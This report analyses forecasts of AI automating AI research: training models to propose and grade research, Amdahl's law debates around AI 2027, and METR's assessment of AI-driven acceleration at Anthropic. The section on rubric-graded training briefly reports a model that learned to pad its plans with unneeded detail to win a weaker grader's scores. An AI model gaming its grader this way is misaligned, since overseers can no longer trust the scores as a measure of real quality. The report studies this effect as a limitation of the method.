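After 68 rounds, the average score had risen from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best score in each round showed no clear improvement. By then 119 of the 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. The model had learned to make safe suggestions. If every idea that ran had only matched the original program's score, a rise from 63% to 80% in the share that ran would explain the whole gain. This training improved the average idea, but research depends far more on the best one.

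The experimental results were more useful when Si and colleagues showed them to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read the results of earlier ideas and proposed new ones. Over ten rounds, it found a method that cut the small model's training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The feedback therefore contained useful information, but the standard form of reinforcement learning did not turn it into a lasting skill.

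Si and colleagues did not test whether the ideas would work on larger models. There is a real risk that they would not, since the result from Anthropic's team of Claude agents did not transfer cleanly to production models. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt accepts that companies generally can't train at the full scale of real research, but thinks transfer from cheaper tasks might not be very hard. Companies could also include in training some attempts whose experiments cost many times more than running the AI itself.

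A model that predicts the results of experiments could replace some of them. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which describes a study where human researchers carried out both human and AI ideas, proposes training such models on past results and using them to score new ideas. Feedback would then take very little time or compute. But if the predictor consistently overrated some kind of idea, an AI trained on its scores would learn to propose more ideas of that kind.

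### Do companies already have the missing records?

When researchers work through agents, the sessions record failed runs, changes of plan and small technical tricks as text. *The Last Human-Written Paper* points out that these records capture the history that papers omit, although there is no standard way to preserve it. OpenAI's agents now run for a combined total of several workdays per researcher each day, so frontier companies are accumulating large private records of their own research.

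Public work suggests that such records can help. Gong and colleagues report that training on their project histories improved models' choices of what to do next in new projects. They also turned the histories into written advice. When given this advice, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested experiments that were better at revealing why something had happened. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026) describes a private dataset of moments when scientists intervened in an agent's work. The dataset includes rejected ideas and reasons not to go ahead, which papers rarely contain.

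Companies can also record research done by AI. *Scientist World* (2026) contains about 6,400 hours of such research. The average attempt lasted 5.4 hours and ran 25 experiments, and each solution comes with a measured improvement over the published result. Artificial histories of human-style research are harder to get right. *IdeaTrail* (2026) reconstructs 1,170 of them from finished research, and warns that they may be tidier than real projects and include too few failures.

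A log records what a researcher chose, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The company may also have to wait months to learn whether the choice was good. A model that only imitated the logs would learn the researchers' mistakes too, and AI 2027's superhuman researcher must match the best human researchers. Logs are therefore most useful when a later result shows which choices worked.

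AI agents may not make good use of records of their past work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tested five frontier agents on nine families of related research tasks. On average, keeping code and notes from earlier tasks helped the agents get more from a fixed budget. But after the experimenters controlled for differences in timing and in the number of solutions tried, only Sonnet 4.6 still benefited substantially.

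### Can AI models grade research?

When research can't be checked automatically, another AI might grade it. Tong and colleagues used their citation predictor to train a second model to propose research ideas. Three other AI models rated the trained model's ideas as having more potential than the original model's 81.5% of the time. When an AI with no citation training replaced the predictor as the grader during training, the figure was still 73%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the predictor had learned from citations. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning with an impact predictor produced ideas that AI judges rated higher than those produced by imitation.

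Nobody carried out the ideas in either study. That is a serious weakness, because Si and colleagues had found earlier that AI ideas often look convincing but don't work when human researchers try them. Training on an AI judge's opinion could make ideas more convincing without making them more effective.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, gave the grader more guidance. An AI read thousands of papers and extracted a research goal from each, with a list of ten things that a good plan for that goal should include. During training, a model wrote plans without seeing the lists, and a copy of the original model used the lists to grade the plans. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original's for 70% of goals, and gave them an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original's. A model trained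 on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, according to AI graders.

Imitation did much worse in a test on a smaller model. When Goel and colleagues trained the model to copy sample plans, the share of requirements it met fell from 12% to 3.4%. This may be partly because the sample plans were vague.

The grader became less reliable after about 120 training steps, when its scores kept rising but those of a stronger AI stopped keeping pace. The plans had begun to include unnecessary detail that the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the model from step 100, but the experts still usually found the original model's plans more feasible than the trained model's. A company training the world's best model would have no stronger AI to check the grader against, so it would need human experts.

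In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) graded completed experiments instead of plans. They removed a figure from a paper and gave their agent, Faraday, an hour and a seventh of a chip to reproduce the figure. Faraday, a small model that directs a much larger coding agent based on GPT-5.5, usually had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the paper's claim.

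An AI judge inspected the code and compared the result with the hidden figure. It scored the attempt on five criteria, including whether the experiment tested the claim and whether the agent had been honest. It also estimated how much each of the agent's steps had contributed, so that training could reward good decisions within a long attempt. This addresses the problem of identifying which decision caused a result, although Falck and colleagues note that another group had tried something similar without success.

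Faraday was trained only on machine learning papers. On papers that apply AI to other sciences, it still beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks, compared with 73% in machine learning. Its average score on the science papers was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. These scores come from the same kind of judge used to train it, but human experts also rated Faraday's work higher where the judge had scored it higher.

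This is the best evidence so far that AI grading can teach research skills that carry over to new problems, because Faraday had to design and run real experiments from incomplete descriptions. However, each attempt took at most an hour, and someone else had chosen the question. The judge could also look up the answer in the original figure, whereas a company testing a new way to train its models has no such figure.

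## How much does automated coding help if other research work stays slow?

If AI learns to code well before it learns the rest of research, people will still have to do the rest at human speed. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much that limits the gain. Engineers use it to predict how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it. If *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

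total speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 80 of which are coding, and AI makes coding 30 times faster. The coding now takes less than three days, but the other 20 days of work remain, so the project takes about 23 days, a speedup of 4.4x. Even instant coding would leave those 20 days, so the speedup can't exceed 5x.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speedup if that share is 30 times faster | Speedup if that share takes no time |
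|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9x | 2x |
| 80% | 4.4x | 5x |
| 95% | 12x | 20x |
| 99% | 23x | 100x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for slow work outside coding. They assume that a superhuman coder (SC) makes coding about 100 times faster but research only 5 times faster, which is what Amdahl's law gives if coding is 81% of the work. Their later multiplier of 25x allows at most 4% of the work to stay at human speed, and their multiplier of 2,000x allows at most 0.05%, or 72 seconds of a 40-hour week.

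### Newman's objection

The blogger Steve Newman argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that speedups this large are implausible. By his reading, AI 2027's estimates of how long each stage would take without AI's help add up to roughly 120 years. The first stage, from saturating RE-Bench to a superhuman coder, is estimated at 30 to 75 months. The scenario fits all the stages into a few years, which Newman thought could happen only if AI sped up almost every detail of the process.

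Newman also thought that the authors' split between choosing experiments and carrying them out left out a lot of work. Companies also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and try models out informally. He expected the list to grow, since fields such as law or business planning may each need their own data, their own ways of judging answers and help from experts. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. If a company can't tell good legal analysis from bad, faster coding won't help it much in training a better legal model.

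The takeoff forecast already contained a reply to the objection based on Amdahl's law. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in running them. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2x. But if the AI picks experiments that are four times as valuable, progress is four times as fast, even though each experiment takes as long to run as before. Amdahl's law limits how quickly a fixed list of tasks can be completed, but an AI can also speed up progress by choosing more valuable tasks.

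Newman answered that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that will probably arrive long after coding. This is a good answer for the superhuman coder (SC), since the takeoff forecast gives it only 25th-percentile research taste. An AI with below-average taste can't make up for slow work elsewhere by choosing better experiments. But Lifland saw taste as a single, fairly general skill that need not come long after coding.

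### What do the milestones include?

Much of the argument in the comments was about what terms meant. Newman had assumed that "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) meant a system that was superhuman at the work of people with that job title. He called it "a very bad term" for a system meant to do all the work of producing better models, and asked the authors to list what each milestone covered.

Lifland replied that the milestones cover everything a company's researchers and engineers currently do to make AI better at AI research, though the superhuman coder (SC) milestone covers only the engineering. He would mostly leave out work that other people do, chiefly data collection. He had not spent much time on where to draw that line, because he expected AI's skills to be more even across tasks than Newman did. Part of Newman's objection remains, since a company must still get its data, but the authors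 expect AI-generated data to reduce that problem.

Ryan Greenblatt, who is not an author of AI 2027, suggested reading each milestone as describing the AI's weakest relevant skill. On this reading, an SAR must match the best human researchers even at the task that would otherwise be the bottleneck. An author added that an SAR could be slightly worse than people at a few activities, as long as it did the whole job 30 times faster.

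Newman gave an example with 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is little or no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, so research can't go more than 100 times faster. Greenblatt replied that an SAR would do those ten activities 30 times faster too, even if it did them no better than a person, which would raise the limit to 3,000 times.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can, by definition, do all the research work that humans do, so no slower human work remains to limit the overall speedup under Amdahl's law. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew his claim that the law would limit progress after each milestone. The remaining dispute was over how long it would take to reach the milestones.

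Lifland also pointed out that Newman's 30 to 75 months, the estimated time from AI saturating RE-Bench to an SC, assumes continued growth in computing power, while the later estimates assume none. The 120-year total therefore mixes two kinds of estimate, although the first stage is too short to change the total much.

Even when AIs do all the work, research speeds up less than the workforce grows. An SAR workforce has 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, but its multiplier is only 25. A major reason is limited computing power for experiments, and Greenblatt argued that people who doubt the largest speedups should base their case on this limit. Coordination also reduces the gain from adding workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many workers make research only about three times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*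 argues more generally that extra effort helps only as far as a company can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

Newman still found the large multipliers hard to believe. Greenblatt asked him to imagine an AI company with only 300 employees, all of ordinary ability and working 100 times slower than normal. He argued that if this company would make much less progress than OpenAI with the same chips, a company with faster, better and more numerous workers should make much more progress than OpenAI. Greenblatt and Lifland develop this argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*.

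The comparison is less useful for a superhuman coder (SC), because it changes the whole workforce instead of just the coding. Under Amdahl's law, slowing down coding also affects a project more than speeding it up by the same factor. If coding is 80% of the work, making it 30 times slower makes the project take about 24 times as long, but making it 30 times faster speeds the project up only 4.4 times. Greenblatt accepts that the symmetry between slowdowns and speedups could fail, but doubts that it fails badly.

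### How long would the stage between SC and SAR last?

Until AI reaches the SAR milestone, people do some of the work and can delay the rest. The length of this stage depends on how much research it requires and how much the SC speeds it up. The table uses the low end, median and high end of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of how long this stage would take human researchers, and leaves out their 15% chance that there is no gap.

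| Time humans would need alone | Multiplier stays at 2 | Multiplier stays at 5 | Multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 9 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 years | 2 years | 10 months | 5 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |

The last column is closest to AI 2027's simulation, which gave a median of 0.3 years. FutureSearch's forecasters expected 0.55 years, with an 80% range of 0 to 2.1. A steadily climbing multiplier means that AI takes over the remaining work gradually. If one essential skill lags, the multiplier may stay near 5 until AI acquires it. That would roughly double the length of the stage, which matters less than being wrong about the years of research required.

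Newman thinks the authors are wrong about that. He considers 1.5 to 10 years unreasonably short if an SAR has to master such a wide range of work. He also cites Hofstadter's law, a joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Greenblatt agreed that the human-only estimates could be too short for this reason, but noted that they were already long. Lifland gave the law little weight because his own mistake had been to expect progress to take too long. Three years earlier, his median for artificial general intelligence had been around 2060.

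Lifland expects the stage after the SC to be short mainly because months-long coding projects are vague and hard to check along the way, much like research. An AI that can handle them has probably learned much of what research requires. In his follow-up, Newman took this to mean that an SC would be close to general intelligence, and that a company would have to build it without an SC's help. Lifland's argument for a short stage after the SC is therefore also a reason to think the SC itself is harder to reach.

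Evidence from 2026 supports Newman's view that AI's skills are uneven. OpenAI's agents did far better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code, though an SC must do both. But this unevenness could also shorten the next stage, because AI's research taste can keep improving while a company waits for the weakest engineering skill to improve.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which succeeded AI 2027's original model, is somewhat closer to Newman's view. It assumes less speedup from AI before coding is fully automated, which is a major reason it predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the original did. Lifland told AXRP that in the new model, unlimited coding labour speeds up research roughly 15 times if research taste doesn't improve. His median estimate for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence is two years, but he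 gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

### What changes when coding becomes cheap?

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but a company would reorganise its work if coding took almost no effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland base their 5x estimate on such changes rather than on the share of time that coding takes.

The largest change is in how a company divides its chips. It normally splits them among several projects, partly because any one project would leave them idle while people wrote code. With near-instant coding, it could give all of them to its best project for a while, which AI 2027 guesses would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times. Designing smaller experiments would multiply that by 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs and stopping failed runs early would together do the same. More elaborate experiments would contribute another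 factor of 1.1 to 1.5. AI 2027 then subtracts up to 20% because copies of the same AI share blind spots. Together these guesses give 5.8x, which it lowers to 5x.

If coding were half of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 2x, so reorganisation could matter a lot. But the method is unreliable. It gave 417x for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which the authors rejected as too high, using 25x from surveys instead.

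Faster coding can also create more review work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers for 28 months. By the end, AI wrote most of their code and human review had become the new constraint. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and human review is 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra review. In the standard economic formula, if code and review start out equally important and the amount of review stays fixed, unlimited code raises output by only 26%. If the former coders became reviewers and doubled the amount of review, output would rise to about 2.5 times its starting level.

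*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the same problem for any task that people share with AI. Some fraction of the decisions are new to the agent and need human judgement. As long as that fraction is above zero, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort needed, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the project. It stops growing with size only when the fraction reaches zero. In this model, a company whose AI is nearly an SAR is still limited by how much work its people can do.

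### Would the remaining tasks stall progress?

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on this question for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Newman helped to organise the workshop and co-wrote the report with Greenblatt, AI 2027's Thomas Larsen and others.

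Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. In the picture closest to AI 2027, each advance helps AI take over more of the work, so bottlenecks soon disappear and progress explodes. In another, automation continues but produces too few improvements to sustain itself, and progress fizzles out. In a third, which follows Amdahl's law, AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still have to devise new research programmes or operate data centres, which keeps the pace manageable. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

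The fizzle shows that removing the human share isn't enough for an explosion. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), progress accelerates by itself only if a 1% improvement in algorithms, including the help from the better AI it produces, raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. If ideas get harder to find too quickly, even fully automated research slows down.

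The workshop reached no consensus on which picture was right, and Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the question. For example, AI was bad at using a mouse and keyboard in 2025. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. Scores on computer use have since risen sharply, which favours the software explanation in this case. But people who expect slow progress can still argue that AI is automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that automation will stall when those tasks run out.

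They suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing them, and then to setting research strategy. Data on the last two stages may come only shortly before full automation. Newman proposed a test that is easier to apply now, which is whether AI helps with a widening range of research tasks and needs less supervision. Anthropic's measurements of its own research support AI 2027 on both measures. By August 2026, Claude had a large part in almost all of the work and led a fast-growing share of it, though people still supervised.

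## Is AI already speeding up AI progress as a whole?

The time that AI saves individual researchers matters to AI 2027 only if it leads to better models sooner. A company could make all its programmers faster without speeding up its next big improvement. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic by measuring how quickly the company's models were improving, and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was the main reason.

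### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

Anthropic invited METR to do the study, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

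In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. The access included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

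Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this. When a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions, White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that it could not share the missing material with the committee either (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and said Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions.

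### The capability index

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale so that people can compare models released years apart. No single benchmark could do this, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one.

The index gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score is:

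score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

In this formula, raising a score from 90% to 95% takes nearly four times as much extra capability as raising it from 50% to 55%. Small errors in the scores therefore matter much more once models have almost mastered the tests, which METR notes is increasingly the case for the benchmarks Anthropic uses.

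The LessWrong user dprkay points out in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If the index rises twice as fast, time horizons should double in half the time. The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

### How much faster is progress?

The table shows METR's estimates, as Bot Mutiny reports them. Each compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 until then.

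| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year. But the confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers possible errors in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, and the lowest estimate they produced was 1.1x, which is hardly any acceleration.

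METR gives two possible reasons the estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other developers' models. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison would be misleading.

The overall judgement of about 2x also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the METR team agreed with it, but not all.

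Progress may instead have jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued at the old pace. Mowshowitz thinks that public models alone could support this view, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope afterwards. This version fitted quite well, with the later slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. If so, progress did accelerate, but by less than 1.9x, and part of the year's gain came from a jump that may not repeat. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

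### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.6.

This judgement is weaker than the estimate of the acceleration itself. METR had no decisive evidence for it, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's reasons are mostly redacted. In the public part, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls from October,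 in which staff voted with emoji and answered, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

The other evidence comes from ruling out alternative explanations. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, and it had the data to check. dprkay suggests that this may only rule out compute as the cause of a change in slope, and that a larger model could still have caused a one-off jump. The dropped check also means that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic moved compute from safety work to improving its models.

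Hiring is harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor, and by dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it. But Anthropic was already growing before October 2025, and steady hiring helped sustain the old pace. Hiring could explain an acceleration only if the research staff grew faster than before or the new people were unusually good. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but its 80% figure applies to October 2026.

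METR also accepts that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models more closely to benchmarks, which would raise their scores without improving their other work as much. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was a one-time gain that OpenAI had already made a year earlier. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the public index also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. The usual explanation was reasoning models, which companies train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024.

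Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The timing also fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. Since OpenAI's faster pace lasted, Anthropic's could too, even without much help from AI.

The public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's progress sped up because of AI or because the company caught up on reasoning. METR may have seen data that does, since it had unpublished figures on reinforcement learning. Future scores should help. If Anthropic has only caught up, its progress should settle at the new rate, but if AI is the cause, the rate should keep rising as the AI improves.

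### Does the estimate miss messy work and judgement?

AECI covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, and METR is unsure how well the result applies to other work. Critics of AI 2027 stress this gap. Models could start improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks without improving any faster at handling vague requests or choosing experiments.

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work was widening. In OpenAI's data on its own research, he finds that the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. At 50% reliability, however, OpenAI's published success rates imply a horizon that grew about as fast as METR's from March to October. Reliability may be improving more slowly than typical performance.

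But the limitation applies mainly to what the new models can do. The research that produced them required people to choose experiments, work in a huge codebase and make sense of unclear results. If AI made that research yield improvements much faster, then either it sped up some of this messy work, or it sped up the rest so much that the messy work held back progress less than critics expected.

The AECI results may be less impressive than they seem, because raising scores on well-specified tasks may be the easiest kind of AI research to speed up. Researchers can test each change against the same kind of task. They get slower feedback when trying to improve AI's performance on long, vague projects, so AI might help less with that work, and AECI can't detect the difference.

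People also still supplied most of the judgement. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore came mainly from AI helping people. This shows that AI can be very useful before it has a top researcher's taste, but it doesn't show when AI will have that taste.

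### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. In its argument, Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

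By August that possibility had become the main question. In its public Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

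METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models could already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, defines a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when two conditions hold:

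- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- This is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

The second condition is easy to meet, because the cause only has to be plausible. It is less clear whether the first is met. The central estimate is 1.9x, with a confidence interval that extends down to 1.5x, and it covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but METR's public figures are also compatible with a company still somewhat below the threshold.

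### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a far larger speedup in researchers' work. Her argument has three steps.

First, AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as usual for overall progress to be twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

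Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas, so speeding up their work alone speeds up progress by less. Cotra uses a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) in which labour and experiment compute matter equally. In this model, the speedup in algorithmic progress is the square root of the speedup in labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

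Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She guesses that the speedup must be about 10x after several months, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

The second step depends heavily on the weight given to labour. The table shows the results for weights higher and lower than Cotra assumes, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

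| Weight of labour | Labour speedup needed for 2x algorithmic progress | Labour speedup needed for 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7x | 4.8x |
| 50% (Cotra's assumption) | 4x | 9x |
| 30% | 10x | 39x |

Cotra notes that her 10x is close to the 12x in Anthropic's Slack polls. This agreement gives her figure only limited support, because earlier surveys suggest that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up, and that the speedup is larger than the increase in the value of their work. Adjusting the 12x for both problems, by the same factors as for Anthropic's April survey, leaves an uplift in value of about 4x to 5x. In Cotra's model, with compute and algorithms each providing half of normal progress, that uplift would make AI progress about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. This is below METR's central estimate but within its range, so the polls are consistent with a substantial effect even after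 large reductions.

A tenfold speedup is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own measurements. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, by human working time. Even if that part had taken people no time, AI would have had to cut the time they spent on the other 74% by about 86% to make them ten times faster overall. That seems unlikely for work that people were still directing, although AI could also have helped them choose more valuable work. Either the true speedup in labour is well below 10x, or AI helps much more than its share of the work suggests, or other causes explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

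### What would a sustained doubling show?

A doubling of the overall pace of progress is less than AI 2027 forecasts for even its first milestone, the superhuman coder. In the scenario, about half of normal progress comes from compute, which the progress multiplier doesn't cover, so a doubling due entirely to AI would mean a multiplier of 3. The superhuman coder has a multiplier of 5, which would triple the overall pace. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has a multiplier of 25, which would make overall progress 13 times as fast.

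By Amdahl's law, AI without good research taste could produce a multiplier of 3 by instantly doing two thirds of the work while people did the rest, including every decision about what to study. So a company could sustain a multiplier of 2 for years without having a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whereas AI 2027's schedule requires the multiplier to keep rising.

But if Cotra is right that ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution would have to keep growing just to hold the pace at double. A lasting doubling would then be evidence that AI was still getting better at research or taking over more of it.

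In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. A revised version adds that the speedup could come from better coding help, better performance at research itself or something else, and that the source of the speedup affects how much closer full automation is.

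The doubling counts against the view that faster labour would have little effect because compute for experiments is scarce. Davidson thinks it rules out the strong form of that view, which he has seen economists defend. But he always found it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later, and one year at twice the old pace can't rule that out. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details behind that finding.

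## How have the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts?

The authors moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier dates in April, August and November 2026. They also changed which milestones they were forecasting, so dates in different rows of this table are comparable only when the milestone is the same. Except in the last row, each date is the forecaster's median.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
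|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | 2028 | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder (AC) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder (AC) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder (AC) | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Halstead likely in 2027 |

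The automated coder (AC) replaced the superhuman coder (SC) as the main coding milestone in December 2025. An AC using 5% of a company's computing power has to be as productive as all of the company's human coders would be without AI. It doesn't need the SC's thirtyfold advantages in speed and numbers.

The authors removed the same advantages from their definition of an SAR, which now has to fully automate coding and match the research taste of the company's best human researcher. AI 2027's SAR arrives in August 2027, so the November forecast gives a similar date for an easier milestone.

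The authors also forecast top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) use this definition.

### Why did the forecasts first move later?

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since he joined OpenAI in late 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him that AI would need time to get from doing well on benchmarks to doing real work.

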